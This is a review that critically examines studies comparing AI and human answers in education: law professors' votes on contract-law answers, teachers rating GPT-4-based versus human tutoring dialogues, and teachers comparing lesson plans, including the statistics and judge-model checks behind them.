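Contract law is a good subject for testing a win rate because professors judge many answers by how well they are argued, rather than simply marking them right or wrong. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had sixteen American law professors choose between short answers by their colleagues and short answers by language models. The professors preferred the models' answers 75.33% of the time.

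In *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a Stanford Law School podcast interview, the study's senior author, Julian Nyarko, recalls giving contracts students an AI tutor in 2024. The teaching staff had to monitor every conversation and often correct the tutor. The study grew out of Nyarko's interest in whether newer models could work without that supervision.

### Questions, answers and votes

All sixteen professors taught first-year contracts from the same casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. Each submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose 40 of them, ten in each of four categories: the content of a case or statute, legal doctrine, hypotheticals (invented facts that the student must apply the law to) and policy. One hypothetical concerns a $10,000 prize for the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz. The sponsor revokes the offer through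 a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there, and the student asks whether the winner can still claim the money. One policy question is why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

Most of these questions had a fairly definite answer, although the paper presents law as a field without answer keys. The professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten hypotheticals. They labelled ten as unclear, six of which were policy questions.

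Each professor then answered about ten questions written by others, which produced an expert baseline of 153 answers. The instructions were to write what they would say in office hours, spend no more than three minutes writing each answer, and avoid research if possible. For 14 of the answers, the professor reported that they didn't teach the topic or had to look something up. Excluding these answers hardly changed the results.

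The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. Gemini worked without reference material. NotebookLM, a Google tool that runs largely on the same model, looks up passages in documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. Both were prompted to answer briefly, as a contracts professor would in office hours, without bullet points, and in 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, with up to 155 if the question needed it.

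The researchers took these limits from sample answers that the professors had submitted with their questions. The middle half of the samples ran from 50 to 108 words, so about a quarter were shorter than 50 words, but the prompt didn't allow the models to write answers that short. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the answers the professors actually compared.

The voting took place in August 2025. Professors saw a question with two unlabelled answers side by side and had to choose the one they would rather give to a student. Nobody judged their own answers, and some pairs compared one model with the other. The professors cast 2,918 votes, with a median of 200 each. In trial runs a choice took about 45 seconds, roughly the time needed to read two 90-word answers. The votes therefore reflect quick expert impressions, made with little time to check citations.

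The participants appear to be co-authors of the paper. Sixteen of its 21 authors work outside Stanford, at fourteen law schools, which matches the paper's description of the participants as sixteen professors from fourteen schools. They knew what the study was testing. They had also volunteered. The researchers invited all sixty professors who had used the casebook in the previous four years, and 44 did not take part. Professors at the fourteen top-ranked law schools made up 38% of the participants but 22% of those invited. Volunteers may be more open to AI than their colleagues, although Nyarko says that many of the participants didn't expect the models to come close.

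It's also possible that some professors recognized the models' writing. The researchers standardized the formatting and deleted remarks such as a model's warning that it was not a lawyer. Nyarko says no participant reported being able to spot the AI answers, but he can't rule out that some could.

### Who won, and against whom

Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors and NotebookLM won 74.75%. The professors' win rates against the models varied far more, from 2.96% for the worst to 51.15% for the best. The 75% figure is therefore a model's chance of beating an answer from this particular group of professors. By this measure, switching to a model would give the worst professor's students a preferred answer almost every time, but would gain the best professor's students nothing.

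The raters varied less, and all sixteen chose the models' answers more often than their colleagues', with a median of 75.81% and a minimum of 56%. A few enthusiasts therefore can't explain the result. The paper's confidence intervals for win rates are too narrow because they treat every vote as independent. But wider intervals would not put the overall direction in doubt, since even the most sceptical rater leaned towards the models.

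Win rates varied little by type of question. Gemini's ranged from 74.24% on hypotheticals to 77.17% on cases and statutes, and NotebookLM's ranged from 72.69% to 76.80% on the same two categories.

NotebookLM won only 40.36% of its direct comparisons with the other model, although the two had done almost equally well against the professors. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength, would predict about 48% from their win rates against professors. It doesn't quite fit these votes, perhaps because professors notice different things when both answers are thorough.

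Access to the casebook didn't help NotebookLM much either. Even on questions answerable from the casebook, NotebookLM won only 42.07% of its comparisons with Gemini. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini could already handle first-year contract law without the casebook, that long documents can make a model's answers worse, or that NotebookLM's built-in instructions hurt its answers.

The professors could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm a student's learning. On average, a model answer was flagged at least once by 3.53% of its raters, and a professor's answer by 12.06%. The rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%. Without the professor with the highest rate, the average would still be about 10%, so one person's bad answers don't account for the gap.

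These flags measure how often an answer looked harmful to a specialist who read it quickly. Nyarko gives an example of a missed problem from another project, where a company charter drafted by Claude looked fine to him but a colleague who specializes in venture financing called it trash. The raters in the contracts study were judging their own subject, so they were less likely to miss such problems. They could still have missed a small error in a fluent answer in 45 seconds.

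The three-minute limit matters more for interpreting the win rate. When asked what the models did well, Nyarko said their answers were often more complete and covered edge cases and exceptions to exceptions, while the professors went straight to the point. One would also expect this difference if the professors had to write quickly. With half an hour and a library, many would probably have covered the exceptions too.

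The study is good evidence about quick written replies, which students often get after class. It is much weaker evidence about how well the professors know contract law or how good their explanations could be. Written replies also leave out part of office hours, where the professor can ask what the student has misunderstood.

### Whether the professors shared a standard

Salinas and colleagues report that professors preferred the models' answers, and argue that the votes reveal a shared professional standard, which the models met. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, co-author Sarath Sanga describes this as the latent standard by which lawyers evaluate one another's arguments. If such a standard guided the votes, professors should agree about particular pairs of answers more than we would expect from their shared preference for models' answers alone.

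To test this, the researchers took every pair of a Gemini answer and a professor's answer that at least two raters had seen. If $K$ raters saw the pair and $c$ of them chose Gemini, the share of agreeing pairs of raters is

$$A = 1 - \frac{2c(K-c)}{K(K-1)}$$

They compared this with a lower bound, $L = |1 - 2p|$, where $p = c/K$. In their account, raters who shared a preference for model answers but otherwise followed their own tastes would agree at a rate close to $L$. Observed agreement was usually well above $L$, which they took as a sign that the raters shared a common standard.

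The trouble is that $A$ and $L$ both come from the same split of votes. Let $m$ be the number of votes for the less popular answer. Then $L = 1 - 2m/K$, and

$$A - L = \frac{2m}{K} - \frac{2m(K-m)}{K(K-1)} = \frac{2m(m-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

This can't be negative. It is zero when $m$ is 0 or 1 and positive in every other case, however the raters made their choices. An average pair of answers in the study received about four votes, and with four raters there are only three possible results:

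| Split of votes | Agreement | Lower bound | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 33% | 0% | 33 points |

An excess arises only from the split in which the raters agree least. If four raters each picked Gemini with 75% probability without reading the answers, the excess would average about 7 points. An excess over this bound therefore does not show whether professors share a standard.

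A fairer benchmark is the agreement that independent votes would produce, which is $1 - 2W(1-W)$ for a win rate of $W$. Salinas and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their published figures allow a rough version:

| Category | Gemini's win rate | Agreement by chance | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheticals | 74.2% | 62% | about 65% | 0.08 |
| Cases and statutes | 77.2% | 65% | about 68% | 0.09 |
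| Doctrine | between these two | 62–65% | about 65% | 0.01–0.08 |
| Policy | between these two | 62–65% | about 77% | 0.35–0.40 |

The figures are approximate because the paper rounds the observed agreement and calculates it only from pairs with several raters, while the win rates cover all votes. Small errors could move the lowest kappas to zero or double them, but could not make them large.

In three of the four categories, professors agreed little more than they would have by voting independently with a common preference for Gemini. The exception is policy, where kappa is similar to the 0.37 estimated earlier for the professionals who graded GPT-5's work in GDPval. Policy also has the most questions without a clear answer, and a shared sense of quality would be most interesting to find on those questions. This is the paper's best support for its claim, but it comes from only ten questions,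 and a handful of very weak answers by professors could have produced much of the agreement.

Weak answers could also explain why agreement on hypotheticals and cases was about 3 points above chance. Agreement rises above chance by twice the variance of support between items. If the professors' own win rates were spread evenly from 3% to 51%, their standard deviation would be about 14 points, which would add about 4 points of agreement. Professors may mostly have agreed about which colleagues had written poor answers. That requires a much less demanding shared standard than a common view of what makes a legal argument good.

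Other evidence in the paper supports this. For each rater, the researchers used only other people's votes to measure how strong the competing professor was, then correlated this with whether the rater chose the model. The correlations were generally negative, so raters tended to choose the model less often when it faced a professor whom others rated highly. This is a better test than the lower bound because raters who voted at random would have a correlation near zero. But it measures professors' strength across all their answers, so it again shows agreement about who writes well, not necessarily about individual answers.

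The same analysis addresses the worry that models write answers just good enough to please an average professor. If they did, professors whose own answers won most often should have been harder to impress. Salinas and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind, but with only sixteen professors they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The introduction also mentions support from analyses using "rescaled inter-coder correlation". The paper never defines this measure or reports a result for it in the main text or the supplement, so these analyses can't count as evidence.

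### Length, reading ease and the unexplained remainder

A preference for models might come from the way they write. To test this, Salinas and colleagues measured seven style features of every answer: length, reading ease, structure, confidence of tone, nuance, references to legal sources and "pedagogical support". They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts a vote from the differences between the two answers:

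$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = \sum_f \beta_f\,(f_A - f_B)$$

where $f_A$ is the value of feature $f$ in answer A and $\beta_f$ is its weight. Three features had a statistically significant weight. The last column shows what each would do in an otherwise even pair if answer A scored one standard deviation higher than answer B:

| Feature | Weight | Chance that A wins |
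|---|---|---|
| Length (on a logarithmic scale) | 0.63 | 65% |
| Pedagogical support | −0.37 | 41% |
| Reading ease | −0.26 | 43% |

The weights of the other four features were all between −0.06 and 0.06.

Length had a strong effect even though the study tried to match lengths. The researchers gave the models a word range that fitted the professors' answers overall, but a professor could still have to choose between a 100-word answer by Gemini and a 40-word answer by a colleague.

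The negative weights are more surprising, since the instructions asked raters to consider clarity and pedagogical usefulness. But the measures are crude. Reading ease is the Flesch score, which rises with short words and short sentences, so an answer loses points for using the term "promissory estoppel" even when the student needs to learn it. Pedagogical support counts question marks and phrases that guide the reader. When an answer was meant to resolve a student's confusion, raters may have seen a question back to the student as evasive. The authors warn that the weights don't show cause and effect, and suggest randomly varying the style of answers to learn more.

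They then used the regression to predict how often the models would win on style alone. They sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted win rate and found that the models generally won more often than predicted. The gap was largest in the group where style favoured the models least. They conclude that content explains at least part of the models' advantage.

That conclusion is probably right, and it fits Nyarko's impression that the models' answers were more complete. But the size of the remainder is not an estimate of how much content mattered. The remainder includes everything the seven measures missed, in style as well as content. Typing errors, abrupt phrasing and a half-finished sentence in a three-minute answer could all lose a professor votes without affecting any of the seven measures much. The remainder also leaves out some of the value of better content, because covering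 an exception takes words and the weight on length includes part of that value.

### A judge model for newer systems

The professors voted on only two systems, both from Google. Salinas and colleagues used a judge model, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, to rank other systems. They prompted it to act as an experienced contracts professor and to weigh accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a first-year student.

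They first checked Maverick against the professors' votes on 754 different pairs of answers. For each professor in turn, they did the following:

1. Remove that professor's votes.
2. Find the majority verdict of the remaining raters on each pair the professor had judged, and drop pairs with a tie or no other rater.
3. Count how often the professor agreed with this majority, and how often Maverick did on the same pairs.

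Maverick matched the majority about as often as the most typical professor did, and more often than most of the others.

This is a reasonable way to compare a judge model with individual people, but the test is easier than it appears. Dropping ties removed about 14% of the pairs, including some on which professors were most divided. More importantly, if the majority nearly always favours the same side, a judge can match it by always picking that side, without reading the answers.

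Suppose four raters see each pair of a model answer and a professor's answer, and each independently picks the model with a probability of 75%. If one rater is removed, the majority of the other three will favour the model in 84% of pairs. A rule that always picked the model would therefore match the majority 84% of the time, while the removed rater would match it only 67% of the time. The real votes were not fully independent, and some pairs contained two model answers, where the rule can't choose. Even so, a judge could beat most professors on this test while having a strong general bias towards model text. The paper doesn't compare Maverick with such a rule. It also doesn't report Maverick's sensitivity and specificity, so readers can't correct its win rates.

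After the check, Maverick judged 42,652 pairs of answers, with four answers per question from each system. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, and the next two places went to ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Behind them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and ChatGPT 5 had similar strengths. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked lowest of the eleven AI systems, and the professors ranked below it.

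Some features of this ranking make the broad pattern believable. None of the ranked systems comes from Meta, so the ranking can't reflect a bias in Maverick towards its own developer's models. Maverick also ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above NotebookLM, as the professors had. The models that beat the professors came from three developers, so the result doesn't depend on one company's style.

The order among the newer models is much less certain. The check tested how well Maverick predicts professors' votes only on text by Gemini 2.5 Pro and a tool built on it. Fiedler's biology test showed that a judge model's error rates can change a lot with the author of the text, and nobody has measured Maverick's errors on contract-law answers by Claude or ChatGPT.

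Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Google may have stopped tuning its models for education, but Maverick might also rate the newer model's style lower than professors would.

The paper's confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. They treat the 42,652 verdicts as independent, although all come from one judge model and 40 questions. The paper also doesn't report whether Maverick was given each pair in both orders, which would have controlled for position bias.

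Salinas and colleagues say they have reasonable confidence in the broader pattern but not in the exact order of closely ranked systems. They go further in the paper's introduction, where they interpret the ranking as evidence that the gap between the strongest models and professors has kept widening. Nyarko also said in the interview that the gap grows quite consistently as models improve. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the professors had already judged in August 2025, ranked above or close to two newer releases. Professors' votes on a few hundred answers by the newest models would be far better evidence for a trend than more verdicts from Maverick.

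### Responses to the study

The legal press mostly repeated the main figures. The ABA Journal headline, *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, goes beyond them, because the study involved no tutoring and no students. TaxProf Blog's *Law Professors Prefer AI Answers* (2026) calls the study rigorous but adds that it is another question whether students will learn as well from AI answers. Salinas and colleagues agree, presenting their results as a first indication and recommending randomized trials in real courses. Nyarko has also said the team isn't advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

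The blog essay *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* accepts that models can write good office-hours explanations but questions whether meeting a shared standard is always desirable. It argues that some of the best law teaching comes from professors who reject the usual framing of a problem or look at a doctrine from an unfamiliar angle. A model that reliably gives answers typical of the profession could be excellent for clearing up confusion but also make legal education more uniform.

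This worry doesn't depend on the paper's agreement test. Even if the professors shared no standard beyond recognizing weak answers, all sixteen leaned towards the same two closely related systems. If their schools acted on that preference, students at fourteen law schools who now hear different explanations would all get their explanations from those two systems.

The essay also stresses that the task was narrow. A real professor might diagnose the student's confusion, connect the question to last week's class, or withhold a clean answer so the student has to work it out. A pairwise comparison between two finished answers doesn't measure any of this, unless a rater values an answer that leaves something open. The negative weight on pedagogical support suggests that these raters generally didn't value such answers.

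Other studies of legal questions have been less favourable to models. Nyarko mentions a study of intellectual property law by Stanford colleague Lisa Ouellette, in which the models did not do as well. Salinas and colleagues attribute such differences partly to their use of newer reasoning models and partly to method. Much of the earlier work scored answers for accuracy, while they asked professors which of two answers they would rather give to a student. Both methods can be right about the same text, because an answer may contain a mistake that a marking scheme would penalize and still be better than what a colleague wrote in three minutes.

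## Teachers comparing human and AI tutoring conversations

Tutoring takes more than one good answer, because each reply depends on what the student has just said. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 people with teaching experience compare conversations led by human tutors with conversations led by a program built on GPT-4. The abstract reports that 80% of these raters preferred the AI tutor for its empathy more often than the human tutors. Across the same votes, the AI tutor's win rate on empathy was 56.5%.

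### Two tutors and a simulated student

The human conversations came from MathDial, a dataset of about 3,000 tutoring conversations about grade-school word problems. MathDial recruited tutors with teaching experience through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, played the student, a child with a particular misconception. MathDial advised the tutors not to give answers away but otherwise let them teach as they would a real student.

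The AI conversations came from MWPTutor, a program that follows fixed rules to decide what kind of reply the student needs next and then prompts GPT-4 to write it. The rules stop the tutor from accepting wrong answers. Plain GPT-4o was less dependable. When the researchers tried it on 30 problems, six conversations had a fault, and in one the tutor accepted that a boy had 11 Lego sets left when the correct answer was two.

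MWPTutor and the human tutors taught the same simulated student, InstructGPT, so they could work on the same problem and mistake without recruiting children. The drawback is that InstructGPT can't get bored or discouraged, so human tutors who are good at noticing frustration couldn't use that skill. The human tutors also knew they were helping a machine.

The comparison used 210 problems, with one conversation from each tutor. MathDial conversations last about ten turns on average, and MWPTutor's last from five to 60. The raters saw only the first five turns of each, so they judged each human tutor on three messages.

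Five raters voted on each pair of excerpts, without being told that either tutor was an AI. They voted separately on four criteria:

- **Engagement:** the tutor understands where the student is struggling and responds to it.
- **Empathy:** the tutor motivates the student and forms a bond. The instructions listed signs of this, such as writing "Good job", blaming the difficulty of the material and not the student, and using "we" instead of "you".
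- **Scaffolding:** the tutor helps the student reach the answer without revealing it.
- **Conciseness:** the tutor makes progress with the question.

Each rater compared 30 pairs in 45 to 60 minutes, or at most two minutes per pair on average to read two excerpts and cast four votes. Raters could call a pair equal but were told to do so sparingly. Two raters each called 21 of their 30 pairs equal on engagement, while many never used the option.

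### Two headlines from one set of votes

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues gave each pair a score, which is the number of votes for MWPTutor minus the number for the human tutor. It runs from −5 to +5. With five votes per pair and ties as half a win, a mean score of $\bar s$ corresponds to a win rate of

$$W = \frac{5 + \bar s}{10}$$

The table shows the published scores and kappas, along with three sets of figures calculated from the published data:

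| Criterion | Mean score | Win rate | Raters leaning to the AI / even / to the human | Published kappa | Kappa between different raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.55 | 55.5% | 23 / 2 / 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Engagement | 0.25 | 52.5% | 20 / 1 / 14 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Empathy | 0.65 | 56.5% | 23 / 5 / 7 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Scaffolding | 0.55 | 55.5% | 19 / 2 / 14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The AI tutor's advantage is statistically significant on every criterion except engagement. On empathy, raters preferred the AI tutor 532 times and the human 395 times, with 123 ties. The 95% interval for the AI tutor's win rate, accounting for variation across both pairs and raters, is roughly 52% to 61%, so the preference is probably real but small.

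The 80% in the abstract is the share of raters who did not lean towards the human tutors, including five who were evenly split. Only 23 of the 35 raters (66%) preferred the AI tutor more often, three of them by a single vote. On conciseness, 23 raters also leaned towards the AI tutor, but the published figure is 71% because fewer of the others were evenly split.

Counting raters, like counting majority verdicts, makes a weak preference look stronger. Suppose all 35 raters had the same slight preference and each voted at random on 30 pairs, with the chances of a win, tie or loss matching the actual shares on empathy. About 81% of them would choose the AI tutor at least as often as the human tutor. A 56.5% win rate is therefore enough to produce the 80%.

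The larger figure alone could easily mislead readers into thinking that most teachers find AI tutors clearly more empathetic. Bocconi University, where two of the researchers work, publicized the study by describing empathy as a human quality that an artificial tutor might now match or surpass. The votes support "match" better than "surpass", and only for empathy shown in three written messages. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between empathy scores and how much more joy a sentiment classifier detected in the AI tutor's messages than in the human's. The instructions told raters to look for praise, so a cheerful tone was a fairly direct way to win votes.

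### Agreement between the raters

The published kappas are low, but they still overstate the agreement. To handle ties, the researchers replaced each rater with two copies. The copies vote the same way unless the rater called the two conversations equal, in which case they vote opposite ways. Five raters become ten copies, or 45 pairs of copies. In five of these pairs, both copies come from the same rater, so they agree except on ties. Raters who voted at random would therefore get a kappa of about 0.1 instead of 0. The last column of the table leaves out those five pairs.

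The raters showed almost no agreement on conciseness beyond what chance would produce. They leaned slightly towards the AI tutor overall, but knowing one rater's vote on a pair would barely help predict another's. This closely resembles the disputed set described earlier, where every item has the same level of support and the dissenting votes fall at random. Agreement was higher on empathy, where two raters agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance.

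Pal Chowdhury and colleagues say that MWPTutor dominates most on conciseness, because that criterion has the highest t-score (the mean score divided by its standard error). But scaffolding has the same mean score, so the higher t-score for conciseness reflects a smaller standard error rather than a larger advantage. The standard error is smaller because the raters agreed less about conciseness.

The average engagement score combines two clear but opposite results. If the student's solution partly matches one that MWPTutor has stored, the program begins by pointing out how far the student was right. Otherwise, it ignores the student's work and starts again. In conversations that began from the student's work, a little under half of the total, the mean engagement score was 1.42, equivalent to a win rate of about 64%. When the program started again, the mean score was −0.84, equivalent to a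 win rate of about 42%.

The researchers suspect that raters marked down the fresh starts because they couldn't see the student's original solution, so they saw no reason to start over. That's possible, but the raters may also have applied the criterion correctly. Under their instructions, it was bad engagement to push a student onto a different approach without explaining what was wrong with the old one. Either way, this split is much more useful to a developer than the overall 52.5%, because it points to a specific part of the program to fix.

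### Three judge models

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues also gave the 210 pairs to three judge models, each of which saw every pair in both orders. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie, which happened in 12% to 25% of cases. These are the AI tutor's win rates:

| Criterion | Human raters | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 56% | 66% | 76% | 65% |
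| Engagement | 53% | 78% | 81% | 64% |
| Empathy | 57% | 82% | 84% | 80% |
| Scaffolding | 56% | 84% | 85% | 82% |

The judges and the raters favour the same tutor on all four criteria, but their scores for individual pairs correlate only weakly. This is possible because a win rate depends only on how often a judge or rater picks the AI tutor, while the correlation depends on whether they pick it in the same pairs. Suppose a judge picks the AI tutor in 82% of pairs and a rater independently picks it in 56.5%. Both favour the AI tutor, but their choices are uncorrelated and match in only $0.82 \times 0.565 + 0.18 \times 0.435 \approx 54\%$ of pairs.

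The raters' disagreements also limit how high the correlation can be. Even if a judge perfectly predicted what raters think of a pair on average, its correlation with the scores of five particular raters would be no higher than the square root of those scores' reliability. If the corrected kappa is treated as the reliability of a single rater, that limit is about 0.7 for empathy and 0.25 for conciseness. A weak correlation on conciseness is therefore almost inevitable for any judge. On empathy, the raters agreed somewhat on which excerpts were better, but the judges' scores mostly didn't reflect that agreement.

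The model judges agreed with one another much more than the human raters did. The judges' published kappa was 0.63 on conciseness, the criterion the human raters agreed on least. Agreement among judges evidently doesn't guarantee that they are measuring something teachers would recognize.

GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 additional criteria from two earlier works on teaching quality suggest that it generally prefers the AI tutor's text. It judged the AI tutor more human-like in 137 of the 210 pairs and the human tutor more human-like in only 26. It also judged the AI tutor better at cultivating a sense of belonging in 159 pairs and the human tutor better in 21, though the researchers think only the students involved could judge this. They read GPT-4o's explanations and found that it often ignored the definition in the prompt and made up its own from the criterion's name. Self-preference could partly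 explain the results, since GPT-4 wrote the AI tutor's messages, but Qwen and Llama were nearly as one-sided on most of the main criteria.

### Why longer conversations seemed more concise

The AI tutor won on conciseness even though its complete conversations were usually longer. MWPTutor's conversation had more turns than the human tutor's in 135 cases and fewer in 68. When it was the shorter one, raters had a 74% chance of picking it as more concise. When the human tutor's conversation was shorter, they picked the human only 40% of the time. (These percentages probably count the consensus label for each pair, since together they imply that the AI tutor won about 65% of the time, well above its 55.5% share of the votes.)

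Part of the puzzle comes from the criterion's name. The instructions asked raters which tutor was making better progress, and the raters saw five turns from each tutor, so they couldn't tell which full conversation was longer. Still, one would expect a tutor who needs fewer turns to make faster progress from the start.

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that human tutors may begin slowly and speed up later, in the part the raters didn't see. They may speed up by giving answers away. In the 45 conversations that allow the comparison, human tutors told the student something outright 40 times, while annotators found no instance of this in MWPTutor's conversations. If this is the explanation, the AI tutor's conversations were longer because it kept making the student do the work, which many teachers would want.

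Showing raters only the opening turns also hid mistakes. In a smaller trial with 30 pairs, plain GPT-4o beat the human tutors by a wider margin than MWPTutor had, even though GPT-4o's conversations were faulty. In the Lego example, its final message broke down into gibberish, but raters would probably never have known.

Another possibility is that MWPTutor's wording gives an impression of progress. A rater who likes a tutor's warm tone may also credit it with making progress, which psychologists call the halo effect. The study's design made this likely, because the same person voted on all four criteria in a row while looking at the same two excerpts. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues did find that one rater's votes on different criteria agreed more than different raters' votes on the same criterion.

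The scaffolding results point the same way. MathDial's tutors labelled the purpose of each message as they wrote it, so the researchers could count how many messages in an excerpt were meant as scaffolding. Converted from mean scores, the AI tutor's win rates were as follows:

| Scaffolding messages by the human tutor | Pairs | Conciseness | Engagement | Empathy | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
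| 0 | 7 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 68.6% |
| 1 | 51 | 51.6% | 52.7% | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 116 | 54.7% | 49.7% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| 3 | 36 | 62.8% | 59.7% | 63.9% | 62.8% |

The seven pairs without any scaffolding are too few to be informative. In the rest, human tutors who used all three messages for scaffolding did worst on every criterion, including scaffolding itself. Perhaps the teachers found three questions in a row unhelpful when nothing was explained or confirmed, and that impression affected all four votes. In the law professors' votes, answers with more questions and guiding phrases also tended to lose. But the group of tutors who only used scaffolding includes just 36 pairs, and tutors may have used more scaffolding when the student was more confused.

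Typing errors could also affect the votes. MathDial's tutors had no spell-checker, and their messages contain misspellings, missing capitals and faulty grammar. The researchers suggest this might make human tutors seem less engaging, but the errors could just as well create a bad general impression that makes a tutor lose votes on conciseness.

Raters hardly agreed on which tutor was more concise, which suggests that neither progress nor typing errors had a large effect. Both are visible to everyone and vary from excerpt to excerpt, so a large effect should have led raters to choose the same tutor in the same pairs. A personal overall impression fits better, because it would make each rater's votes consistent across criteria without making different raters agree. However, the advantage to be explained is only 5.5 percentage points, and something small that affects nearly every pair, such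 as a few typing errors in most human excerpts, could produce it without making raters agree.

Researchers could settle much of this by collecting new votes on edited versions of the same excerpts. If correcting the human tutors' spelling removed the AI tutor's advantage, typing errors would be the cause. To test for a halo effect, researchers could assign each criterion to different raters and check whether results on the four criteria were still correlated. They could also count the solution steps the student completes in each excerpt, which would measure progress without relying on raters' impressions. Finally, they could show raters later parts of the conversations to find out whether human tutors catch up.

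### Studies that favour human tutors

Two Cambridge studies reported in late 2026 appear to contradict these results. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's announcement, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 1), describes AI mathematics teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback, and that the researchers consider the evidence for AI tutors lacking, although the British government plans to provide them to disadvantaged students.

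If "less effective" refers to students' results, this doesn't contradict the votes on MWPTutor, because raters who read three messages to a simulated student can't observe what a real one learns. If it refers to expert judgments of the feedback, the disagreement is more direct, but it could still come from differences between the AI tools or between the human tutors they were compared with.

The other study is a randomized trial by Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of Cambridge's Faculty of Education, with real students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college. According to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), students worked on difficult mathematics problems in two 20-minute rounds, with help from Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human teacher or a search engine with its AI features turned off. Both the AI tutor and the teacher gave hints instead of answers.

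Students with the human teacher solved the most problems, and their ratings of the task's difficulty fell the most between rounds. Students with the AI tutor reported putting in more effort in the second round than those with the teacher. Afterwards, 5.8% of students with the teacher said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor and 32% of those with the search engine. The percentages suggest groups of about 50, so roughly three students with the teacher and ten with the AI tutor reported stress. The groups didn't differ significantly in their willingness to attempt hard problems later.

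Ennion thinks the AI tutor helped students persist, while the teacher was better at noticing and adjusting to confusion and frustration. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, also suggests that people may be better at motivating and challenging students. The tutors in MathDial had no chance to show this ability. An AI tutor could therefore well write warmer messages while a human teacher leaves students calmer.

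The trial took place at one college, and solving more problems with a teacher's help does not establish a learning gain, which would require a test without help. Ennion writes in University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) that a grant paid for "a human teacher", so there may have been only one. If so, the result depends heavily on how good that teacher was.

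Human tutors don't always get better results with real students, either. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describe a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15. Students who chatted with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics, compared with 61% for students with human tutors and 56% for those who got pre-written hints. But human tutors supervised LearnLM. They approved 76.4% of its replies with little or no editing and contributed to the rest.

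## Teachers comparing lesson plans and worksheets

Teachers use lesson plans, so asking them which of two plans they would rather use is a more direct test than asking them to judge a tutor's messages to a student. In *Connecting Feedback to Choice*, Sarkar, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked experienced mathematics teachers this question. The teachers usually chose plans by human curriculum designers, whereas the raters in the contract-law and tutoring studies leaned towards the models. But the teachers preferred the models' plans for one part of the lesson and, with one of the two models, for high-school lessons.

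### Lesson plans from three sources

Sarkar and colleagues wrote 400 requests for mathematics lessons, each with a grade, a curriculum standard, a title and two or three learning objectives. GPT-4, with customized prompts, wrote one plan for each request, and LLaMA-2-13b, a small open-weight model that the researchers had fine-tuned on expert-designed plans, wrote another. For the expert baseline, a search program looked for a matching human-written plan in open collections such as Illustrative Mathematics. The curriculum designers, unlike the models, never saw the requests, so a good human plan could lose because it was a poor match. Both models are far behind current ones, so the pattern of the results matters more than the exact numbers.

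Twenty teachers with more than ten years' experience began the study and sixteen finished it. They compared 529 pairs of plans without knowing who had written them, at a planned pace of two pairs an hour. (The law professors took about 45 seconds per pair.) For each pair they made four forced choices: the better warm-up, the better main tasks, the better cool-down (the activity that closes the lesson), and the plan they would be most likely to use. These are the win rates of the human plans:

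| Criterion | Against GPT-4 | Against LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| Main tasks | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| Cool-down | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| Plan they would use | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| All four together | 58.7% | 53.6% |

The models won on cool-downs and lost on every other phase of the lesson. Differences between teachers or topics can't explain this, because the same teachers judged all the phases of the same plans.

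The combined figures in the last row understate how much the teachers favoured the human plans. They give the cool-down as much weight as the choice of which plan a teacher would use, where the human plans beat GPT-4's 63.6% of the time. The teachers seem to have cared less about the cool-down, since their overall choices are closer to their verdicts on the warm-up and main tasks. On this evidence, a school could reasonably keep the human plans and let a model draft the cool-downs.

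The teachers also left 2,979 comments, which one researcher read and sorted. They praised the human plans for getting students to talk to one another, for structured group work, and for supporting language learners and students with disabilities. They found the models' plans well structured, and liked the problem solving and reflection in GPT-4's cool-downs. They praised LLaMA's high-school plans for their rigour. The human plans received only about half as many comments per appearance as the models' plans, so the reasons for their success are less well documented.

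### Opposite preferences within one win rate

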